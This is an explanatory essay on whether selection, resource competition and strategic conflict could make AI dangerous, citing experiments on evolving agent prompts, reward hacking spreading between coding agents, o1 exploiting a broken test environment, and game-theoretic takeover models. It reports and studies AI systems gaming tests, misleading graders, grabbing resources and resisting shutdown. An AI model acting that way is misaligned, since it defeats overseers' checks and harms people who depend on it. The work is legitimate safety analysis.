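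This claim is testable because it is about whether a feedback loop exists. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built such a loop in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to populations of 20 agents. The agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model gets before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

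In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, while in another, wrong answers were free but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was adapted from that of one of the five most profitable agents. They also ran a neutral version without money and removed agents from it at random. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

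| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fines wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The model is more accurate when it writes out its working, so prompts that discouraged writing saved money but made the answers much less accurate. One late prompt began, "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of this market, every surviving agent was descended from a single founder. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so none of them could have been scheming.

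The experiment satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions. In the neutral version, which had no selection, accuracy appeared to rise, though with only ten runs this could be chance. The fall to 10% is therefore hard to attribute to bias in the rewriting. By Boudry's standard, the prompts had interests, because their future numbers depended on what they made the agents do. His claim is therefore wrong as a general claim about AI, though it may describe most current AI systems.

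The result is also a problem for Cowen's hope that people can control AI with the right incentives. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, the agents did arithmetic badly. The researchers note that this resembles the selfish behavior Hendrycks describes, since the agents kept collecting fees for useless answers. But the researchers had decided not to penalize mistakes. Most real customers would eventually notice that nine sums out of ten were wrong, so the result applies best to work that customers don't check.

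### Selection during training

Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on things like parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems that are struggling to survive. That may be true and still leave room for something like selfishness. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make highly scored behavior more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how this changes the probability, p, that the model gives a particular answer. Leaving out the random noise, it is

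Δp = η p f

Here η is the size of each adjustment and f is how strongly training reinforces that answer. Biologists use equations of this form to describe how variants spread through a population. An answer spreads fastest when it is already common and earns high scores. So answers within a single model differ in fitness, and they are inherited because each round of training starts from the result of the last.

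Selection during training may spread worrying behavior such as reward-seeking, in which an AI system works out what will get a high score and then does it. The simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, training on a task doubles the weight of whatever succeeded at it, and reward-seeking starts with a millionth of the weight of each trick. After training on 21 kinds of task, each trick's weight has doubled once. Reward-seeking works on all of them, so its weight has doubled 21 times and caught up with that of each trick.

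Reward-seeking is perhaps the trait in this debate closest to Hendrycks's idea of selfishness, because a strategy that aims at reward aims at what makes it spread. It isn't necessarily harmful, since a reward-seeking system will give correct answers when the grader can recognize them, but it will mislead the grader when that scores better. The prediction also comes from a toy model, and real training may not let every strategy compete as freely as the toy model does.

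Training can spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that become more common because they occur alongside rewarded ones, much as inaccuracy occurred alongside brevity in the simulated market. A developer who finds a harmful trait in a trained model therefore can't assume that somebody rewarded it by mistake.

### How cheating spreads between agents

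AI systems can also pick up behavior from one another without any change to the underlying model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code would fail one faulty test. They could submit correct code or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

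When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code. Once that record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. They may have taken it as a sign of what the team tolerated, or just seen code that passed the test. Vaid finds some support for both explanations.

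To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated. In the round after it first cheated, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

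These experiments mainly test heredity, and they suggest it is weak. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. A trait that disappears when the conversation ends or the task changes can't build up over generations, unless developers train later models on the transcripts.

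The models also varied in how they behaved. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, which would be good news for domestication. But Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

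The experiments didn't test whether cheating agents leave more copies of themselves, because Vaid didn't remove unsuccessful agents or multiply successful ones. If we treat agents as the things being selected, cheating spread by imitation rather than natural selection. Hendrycks might instead treat pieces of code that way, in which case the cheats had higher fitness than honest solutions because more agents imitated them. Either way, a developer who tests one agent at a time could miss the spread of cheating.

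### From selfish behavior to danger

An agent that cheats on a programming test is a nuisance, but the selfishness argument supports a prediction of catastrophe only if selfish traits keep building up faster than developers remove them. Boudry thinks the opposite is happening, because AI companies retrain models that misbehave, and newer models do better on alignment tests. Better scores could mean that models are improving, or that developers are removing only the faults the tests can detect. To tell which, developers need evidence beyond the tests they use to select models, such as how models behave in real use.

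The traits also have to harm people in general, not just a company's customers or whoever grades the AI system's work. Hendrycks imagines selfish systems that persuade their overseers to give them more freedom and make themselves hard to remove from power grids and banks. People would then lose control over which systems get copied, and AI would no longer be domesticated. This could happen, but only if the systems are good at gaining power and people fail to stop them, and natural selection doesn't guarantee either.

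The institute gives a shorter argument in its summary. Because AI and humanity use some of the same resources, it argues, a self-replicating AI system that spreads efficiently will "sooner or later" take resources that people need to survive. Like the rabies virus, such a system wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people. Boudry replies that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey.

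Boudry's comparison is reassuring only while AI needs people to keep it running, as a parasite needs its hosts. He notes an exception to his rule himself. Our ancestors hunted several species of large animals to extinction, which they could do because they had other things to eat.

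## Competition for land, energy and other resources

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research bases its warning about self-replicating AI on the fact that AI and humanity share some resources. Two parties that share a resource compete for it only if one party's use leaves less for the other. People and AI systems don't compete for the multiplication table, for example, because using it doesn't deplete it. They can compete for sunlight, since a solar panel built in a wheat field takes light from the crop, though one built in the Sahara does not.

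### A model from ecology

Ecologists describe this kind of competition with the Lotka-Volterra equations. For the first of two species, Stratton (2010), in *Competition*, writes

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − αN₂)/K₁

The left side is how fast the population of species 1 is changing. N₁ is the size of that population, K₁ is the number the environment could support if species 1 had it to itself, and r₁ is how fast it grows when there is plenty of room. N₂ is the number of competitors, and α is how much of species 1's room each competitor uses. If a shrub takes half as much from a tree as another tree would, α is 0.5. The population stops changing when N₁ = K₁ − αN₂.

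Suppose Earth could support 10 billion people without AI, and each unit of AI activity uses land and energy that would have supported 0.1 billion people. With 50 units, the human population settles at 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 5 billion. With 100 units, it settles at zero. If each unit takes only a tenth as much from people, the population with 100 units settles at 9 billion.

| Units of AI activity | Billions of people if each unit costs 0.1 | Billions of people if each unit costs 0.01 |
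|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the equation, AI's effect on the human population depends on the overlap, α, and the scale, N₂, but not on intelligence. Even stupid machines would starve everyone if they covered all the farmland, and an AI system running on a single server would starve nobody, however brilliant it was. Intelligence could still matter indirectly, because a clever AI system might find new uses for farmland, find ways to manage without it, or help people grow more food. If AI doubled K₁ to 20 billion, there would be room for 10 billion people even alongside 100 units.

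The growth rate, r₁, drops out of the result as well. Stratton points out that growth rates affect how quickly the two populations reach their final sizes, but not whether they can coexist. So the ability to copy itself in minutes, which gives an AI variant an advantage over other variants, would affect how long people had to react but wouldn't determine whether they survive alongside AI.

The equation for AI has its own ceiling, K₂, and a number, β, for how much room each person takes from AI. Both populations survive if α < K₁/K₂ < 1/β. If people take nothing from AI, β is zero and AI grows to its ceiling. In the example, people then survive only if that ceiling is below 100 units. So something other than people's use of resources, such as a law, a shortage of chips or a lack of customers, has to stop AI's growth before it reaches 100 units.

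### Competitive exclusion

The ecologist Hardin wrote in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) that "complete competitors cannot coexist". If two species live in the same place in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually replaces the other. Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined balance reaches $2 million, the bank takes $1 million, split in proportion to their balances. The second depositor eventually has all the money, but if they start with equal balances, the first depositor's share takes about 47,000 years to fall to 1%.

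The principle is less useful for making predictions than it sounds. Hardin himself says that nobody can test it in isolation, because an ecologist who finds two similar species living together will conclude that they differ in some unnoticed way. He also describes experiments in which Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but not always the same one. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, found that earlier attempts to prove the principle all relied on a very restrictive assumption about growth rates. In their model, any number of species can live on four resources.

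People and AI aren't complete competitors, since people need food and AI systems need electricity. A fairly small difference in resource use can be enough to prevent extinction. Stratton describes two grasshopper species in Montana that both eat grass, but one also eats broad-leafed plants. That species never fell below about three grasshoppers, however many rivals shared its cage.

It is hard to think of a resource that would save people in the same way. AI doesn't need food, but it could use the land, water and sunlight that go into producing it, and Barnett notes that most of what makes up land could be used to run computers instead. AI might also get by on less. Simha (2022) summarizes a rule from the ecologist David Tilman that the species able to persist at a lower level of a shared resource outcompetes the other. In a drought, a data center that recycled its cooling water might keep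 running on an amount too small to meet the nearest town's needs.

### Priced out or dispossessed

AI could deprive people of land and energy in two ways. AI systems or their owners could legally price people out by bidding more for land, power and food. Or AI could take these resources from people regardless of the law.

Suppose a hectare of farmland rents for $300 a year and yields 3,000 kilograms of wheat, enough for 12 people. The rent adds 10 cents to the cost of a kilogram, or $25 to each person's food for the year. Then a company offers $60,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels for a data center. To match that, a farmer would have to charge at least $20 a kilogram, or $5,000 for each person's wheat for the year. A single offer like this wouldn't matter, because the wheat could come from somewhere else. For people to go hungry, demand for land from AI would have to be so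 high that rents soared nearly everywhere, which is the scenario behind Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence.

The landowner and anyone with enough shares in the company do very well out of this. It ruins people who own nothing, can't earn enough, and get no help from a government, a charity or relatives. The translator who lost her clients is somewhere in between. Her house is very valuable because of the land under it, but if she sells it she has to live somewhere else, where land is just as expensive.

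A government could prevent all of this by taxing land and sharing out the proceeds, or by reserving farmland for farming. These are ordinary laws, and landowners would probably be the main obstacle to passing them. If the government did nothing, the police would protect the property rights of whoever owned the solar panels.

To dispossess people rather than price them out, an AI system must have aims that extra land or energy would serve, expect to gain more by taking these resources than by buying them, and be able to keep them when people try to get them back. The last condition depends on who would win a conflict. If all three hold, neither wealth nor generous welfare protects anyone. A billionaire with 10,000 hectares is quite safe from being priced out but would have more land for AI to take.

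### What data centers use now

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. AI's electricity use is growing fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

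Some households are already competing with data centers for power. PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 American states and pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available. At its 2024 auction, the price of those promises rose more than ninefold. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centers, including some not yet built, and households pay part of this through their bills. The effect may not last, because high prices encourage companies to build power plants and new customers can share the cost of existing power lines.

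Land is a much more distant problem. Sunlight delivers roughly 10 million joules a day to each square meter of land (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*). Panels that captured a fifth of it would produce about 23 watts per square meter on average. The world has about 2,000 square meters of cropland per person, so panels covering one person's share would power about 46 kilowatts of computers.

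One unit of AI in the ecological model, the amount that displaces 0.1 billion people, would therefore need roughly 4,600 gigawatts of solar power from cropland, which is more than the world's average electricity use. All the data centers running in 2024 amount to about a hundredth of a unit, and few of them took any cropland. They would have to grow roughly 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, to reach the 100 units at which no people are left.

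All these figures concern people pricing out other people. Companies decide to build the data centers and pay for the power, and they can turn the machines off. Their demand for electricity is evidence of what customers and investors want from AI, but only weak evidence of what AI systems would do for themselves, since machines with no goals, such as aluminum smelters, also use enormous amounts of electricity. Grace (2022) adds in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI systems probably won't receive wages, because they don't need them as motivation, so they wouldn't gain resources just by being good at their jobs.

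An AI system that acquired servers without authorization and kept them after finishing its task would be better evidence of a tendency to dispossess people than the building boom is. The boom still matters in one way, because it would give a misaligned AI system more computers to take over.

### Why an AI system might seek resources

The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the best-known reason to expect such behavior. He describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he argues, it will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because it can play more and better chess with more space, time, energy and matter. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Such a robot could hurt people without being hostile to them, because its goal gives it no particular reason to avoid hurting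 them.

In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he points out that most people file tax returns because it serves their other goals, not because they have a drive to file them. His version of the idea is the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He also argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we can't count on a very intelligent AI system to be moral.

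Agents can therefore come into conflict even if their goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A universe of red cubes could satisfy both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are rivals for it.

The thesis has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

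Benson-Tilsen and Soares expressed the argument mathematically. Their agent acts in a universe divided into separate regions and may not care what happens in some of them. If it can get more resources out of such a region than it has to put in, and those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan includes taking those resources.

In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent tries to get as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region of four bits that the agent doesn't care about, and there are four 0s elsewhere. If the agent leaves people alone, it has to burn two of those 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the human region instead, it gets enough energy to turn all four into 1s.

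It doesn't necessarily help if the agent cares about the human region. An agent that wants 1s there too will change some of the bits and burn others, and people who wanted to keep their 0s will lose them either way. People can't rely on trade either, because the agent trades with them only while it gains more by trading than by taking their resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect trade to be the better option only if the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

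The proof is sound, but it is about an agent that always finds the best possible plan for a fixed goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical system can do this, and that their model can't be used to predict when a more limited system would start to behave as the proof describes.

Grace doubts that companies will want to build anything close to a single-minded maximizer. An AI system could make Walmart more profitable by planning and forecasting, without pursuing every possible way to increase its profits. If single-minded maximizers do a lot of damage, customers have a reason to buy less extreme systems. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

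Grace also points out that gathering resources takes time, so it helps only an agent with long-term goals. Someone who wants to win the timed chess game they are playing, for example, shouldn't leave to raise money for a better chess computer. Omohundro's robot is dangerous only if it also cares about games it might play years from now.

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure favors persistent AI systems over easygoing ones. If OpenAI built an AI system that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He expects companies to keep training for persistence because easygoing systems can't cure cancer. Even a lazy AI system might decide that the easiest way to get something done is to build one that isn't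 lazy.

His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. It scanned the network, found an open control interface, and used it to start the program with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce systems that look for ways around obstacles, but weaker evidence for the resource thesis, because o1 used its access to finish the task and didn't collect anything for later. This behavior fits Grace's picture of capable systems with short-term goals at least as well as Omohundro's.

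### Would a superintelligence spare a small share?

Some people argue that even if an AI system far more capable than humanity sought resources on an enormous scale, it would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so even an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for Earth and give up very little energy.

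Yudkowsky replies that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its resources. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had $170 billion, and $77 is about the same fraction of that as Earth's share of the Sun's output. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. He would have to want to, and there are billions of other things he could spend it on.

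To buy the sunlight, people would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Comparative advantage doesn't protect people here, because it assumes both sides go on existing whether or not they trade. When Europeans reached the Americas, trading with the people who lived there wasn't always more profitable than taking their land.

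Yudkowsky is right that how little an AI system would lose by sparing people doesn't matter if the system doesn't care about them at all, but it does matter if the system cares slightly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their proof to an agent that cares a little about a region. Such an agent takes the region's resources if the gain from using them elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose, by its own standards, in that region. When the gain is less than half a billionth of the agent's income, a very faint concern for people could be enough to stop it.

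Yudkowsky would answer that humans would then be spared because the AI system cared about them, and that the size of the solar system hardly matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everybody's body running, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth alone. He also doesn't believe that anyone knows how to make an AI system care about humans. It would also have to care about the right thing, since an AI system that only wanted humans to continue existing might be satisfied with a few hundred of them in a zoo.

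Another problem with the small-share argument is that an AI system would start on Earth, not with a Dyson sphere, and people already use nearly all the power plants, mines and factories it could reach. At that stage, leaving people what they need would mean giving up a large share of the available resources. That share would become small only after the AI had expanded into space, and everyone might be dead by then. However, people would also be best able to resist at the early stage, and the AI would have the most to gain from trading with them.

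### Expansion over the long run

The Sun's matter may be more valuable to an AI system than its light. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay from January 2025, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is locked up in its mass. With good enough technology, an AI system might therefore prefer to take the Sun apart and build computers from it. A gap in a Dyson sphere would then be no use to us. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to give up most of the matter in the solar system or provide artificial light.

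*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, considers how competition would affect space colonization. Colonists who devote the most resources to sending out new ships reach the next star systems first. After many rounds, the colonists at the frontier are the ones who use up whatever they find to keep moving. The argument does not depend on AI, though AI systems would probably travel better than people.

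In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom also worried that minds might grow faster if they didn't spend resources on leisure, art and perhaps even consciousness. The future could then be extremely productive, with nobody to enjoy it. He thought that preventing this might take a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world with the power to limit competition.

Anyone who spends money on enjoying life is at a disadvantage in this kind of contest. Suppose one group of owners spends 1% of its wealth each year, another spends nothing, and both earn the same return. If they start with half each, the first group's share falls to 1% in about 460 years. Its members could still get richer throughout if total wealth grows fast enough. Hardin's first depositor eventually lost everything because the bank limited the total, and the amount of matter and energy within reach may also limit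 total wealth in the real world.

Even then, people who never sold their land couldn't lose it in a market, however small a share of the world's wealth it became. But they would need somebody to keep enforcing their ownership for as long as the competition lasted.

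## Strategic conflict between AI and humans

An AI system that could defeat everyone who tried to enforce the law could take people's land, whoever owned it. The takeover argument, probably the best-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI, predicts that some AI systems will do this or worse. It needs three premises:

1. Some AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours.
2. They will be able to defeat human resistance.
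3. They will gain more by defeating us than by cooperating with us.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* sets out a common version of the argument for AI risk. It gives several reasons to think that advanced AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be disastrous for us, and that the systems will be competent enough to achieve them. It gives only one reason the systems would fight us, which is that people would oppose their goals and so be a threat to them. That reason isn't enough, because rivals with opposed goals often do better by making a deal than by fighting.

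The argument requires AI to win a conflict, but it doesn't require mass unemployment or natural selection. Suppose everyone has a well-paid job, and there is only one advanced AI system, which nobody has copied or modified. If that system has the goal of controlling the world and is able to achieve it, full employment won't prevent it from doing so. AI systems could also take every job without plotting against anyone.

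People often confuse the ability to defeat someone with a motive to do so. France could presumably conquer Luxembourg, but it has no reason to. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that AI would end up in control if its decisions were only slightly but consistently better than people's. The essay defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. By that definition, an AI system more intelligent than all of humanity can defeat humanity. But then we could learn whether a system was that intelligent only by seeing whether it won, not by testing its knowledge or reasoning.

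### Whether AI could win

The best-known argument that AI could win a conflict with humans is Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Karnofsky sets motive aside and asks what would happen if AI systems tried to defeat humanity, meaning to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks systems about as capable as people would be enough, because there could be so many of them, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a system far more intelligent than any human.

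Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and his estimate relies on this difference. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, so there might soon be billions of them.

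To people who doubt that software without a body could be dangerous, Karnofsky suggests imagining a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilization and can reach us only through the internet. Most of us would find such a population worrying.

Karnofsky's numbers are rough guesses about a system he imagined arriving around 2036, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With a tenth as many copies, there would still be more than ten for every member of the American armed forces. The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that the copies all work together against us. Karnofsky makes this assumption openly, and uses it to answer the objection that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check, since there is no balance of power if every system is on the same side.

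If only 1% of the 300 million copies turned against humans, 3 million rebels would face 297 million loyal copies and humanity. Copies of a single model are likely to share its faults, so it would be odd for only 1% of them to rebel. But systems from different developers might well have different faults and no obvious reason to help one another.

AI Impacts objects that intelligence is only one of the things that help a party gain power, and that AI systems may lack the others. People start with the armies, the power stations and the legal right to switch AI systems off. AI Impacts sees no proven reason why greater intelligence would eventually outweigh every disadvantage in resources.

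Games make it easy to forget that winning depends on resources as well as skill. The essay about the slightly unbeatable opponent estimates that one of the best players of the video game Dota 2 would have 6,561 to 1 odds of winning a match in which all the other players were average. But both teams in Dota 2 start with the same resources. A chess grandmaster who starts with only a king and pawns will lose to many club players.

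AI Impacts also points out that AI's opponents would be people with the latest technology, including other AI systems, and that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, for example. Nobody knows whether winning a war is more like tic-tac-toe or more like chess, where computers had a lot of room to improve.

The clearest evidence from 2026 for the premise about ability comes from computer security. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.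 This skill would help an AI system in a conflict, but it also helps defenders, and Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Mythos is therefore good evidence that AI is becoming a capable attacker, but weaker evidence that it would beat people who also have AI.

There is less evidence about strategic conflict. In 2022 an AI system called CICERO played Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, better than the average human player, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it then broke. But Diplomacy has fixed rules, and players can't shut down an opponent. Success in a forecasting contest would be even weaker evidence that an AI could win a war, because events such as elections don't change to thwart the forecaster. War games between AI systems and experienced officers would be better evidence, provided the officers could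 do anything they would do in a real conflict, including cutting the AI's power.

### What extinction would require

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that it would be easier for an AI system to win a war against humans than to survive without them. They were replying to a 2023 statement, signed by many AI scientists, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI systems run on chips and electricity, which people provide. Before an AI system could safely do without us, machines would have to mine and ship the metals, make the chips, and build the power plants, data centers and cables, all without human help. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, partly because robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Each step would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

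They also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill off three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI system that wanted to keep running would suddenly kill everyone. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the system would take over, because it could then keep people alive to work in the mines. The chances to intervene are also useful only if somebody takes them, and a mining company that automates its last few jobs to save on wages probably won't see that decision as a chance to intervene.

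An AI system could also kill people it depended on, if it didn't understand that it needed them or didn't care how long it lasted. Richards and colleagues accept that a flawed AI system in control of nuclear weapons could cause a massive number of deaths. They think this is more likely with a fairly stupid system than a superintelligent one.

### Why enemies usually make a deal

AI systems with goals that conflict with ours might prefer not to fight us, even if they could probably defeat us. Grace observes that even particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She thinks incentives could also lead some badly aligned AI systems to behave tolerably, though probably fewer of them as they become more capable.

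A standard way to think about strategic conflict in political science comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995). War destroys things that both sides could have used. So if two sides know roughly how a war would turn out, they can usually both do better by agreeing to a similar division without fighting.

Suppose humans and AI dispute resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would get all of them. AI would win with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

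- War is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to AI, so AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.6.
- War is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to humans, so humans prefer any deal that leaves them more than 0.2, which means that AI gets less than 0.8.

Any deal that gives AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better than war for both sides. More generally, if AI would win with probability p and war would cause losses of a to AI and h to humans, the deals that both prefer to war give AI between p − a and p + h. If war causes any losses, some deals fall in this range, however much the two sides dislike each other. The first two premises of the takeover argument could therefore be true and the third false.

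A deal could still be bad for humans. If AI were certain to win a war and would lose the equivalent of only 0.001 of the resources by fighting, it would insist on at least 0.999 of them, leaving humans at most a thousandth. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), says that models like this one have no real application when one side is vastly stronger, and compares the situation to people stepping on anthills. The arithmetic still allows a deal, and a thousandth could be plenty to live on if the total were large enough and the AI were willing to negotiate.

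### Disagreement about who would win

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, we need to explain why wars happen. Fearon's answer, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarizes it, is that rational states fight mainly because they have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they can't commit to keeping a deal.

Suppose AI puts its chance of winning a fight with humans at 0.9, while humans put it at 0.5, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the resources in dispute. AI will demand at least 0.8 of the resources and humans will concede at most 0.6, so they will fight, even though at least one side's estimate is wrong. With these losses, they will fight whenever AI's estimate of its own chances is more than 0.2 above the human estimate.

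Goldstein thinks humans and AI are especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a probability of victory, and the two sides have no past wars with each other to judge from. They might also reason very differently from the same facts. And many people may refuse to believe that AI could be more than a docile tool. If they put AI's chance of winning at zero, they will concede at most 0.1, the amount they would expect to lose by fighting.

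Goldstein's argument requires humans and AI to be wrong in different directions about who would win. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because if both sides have no idea and put their chances at 50%, they can split the resources evenly. The best evidence for this kind of disagreement is his point about human overconfidence. He recommends better tests of AI's military abilities and research into how AI systems work internally, both of which would help reduce these errors.

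### When one side is getting stronger

Measurement wouldn't help much with the other cause of war, because two sides can know the odds exactly and still fight.

Suppose there are two periods, with resources worth 1 in each. If there is a war, each side loses 0.1 once, and whoever wins in the first period gets all the resources in both. AI's probability of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and, because it improves, 0.9 in the second.

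If humans fight now, they have a 0.7 chance of winning resources worth 2, so war is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most all the resources in the first period, which are worth 1. In the second period, AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will demand at least that much, and humans will keep at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, so they attack.

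| | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period, on average | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, if AI uses its later strength | At most 1.2 | At least 0.8 |
| Peace, if AI could promise humans 0.4 in the second period | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The outcome in the last row is better than war for both sides. But when the second period arrives, AI will do better by breaking its promise, and humans can work that out in advance. This is a commitment problem, and it arises even though nobody in the example is irrational, mistaken or especially aggressive.

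With these costs, humans attack only if they expect AI's chance of winning to rise above 0.8. If it rose only to 0.7, humans could keep up to 0.4 in the second period without any promise, and peace would be worth up to 1.4. This supports Goldstein's proposal to cap improvements in AI's capabilities. The cap could still let AI become stronger than people, but both sides would have to believe that it would hold.

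Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI systems have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly help to improve themselves. Sudden gains are especially dangerous, because a gradual shift may allow the two sides to keep adjusting their deal. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Some historians similarly explain the First World War as a German attempt to stop Russia from becoming too strong.

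The same problem could lead to war between states before any AI system had fought anyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that a country might attack a rival that was about to build an AI system far more capable than people, because it couldn't trust the rival to keep its promises once the system was built.

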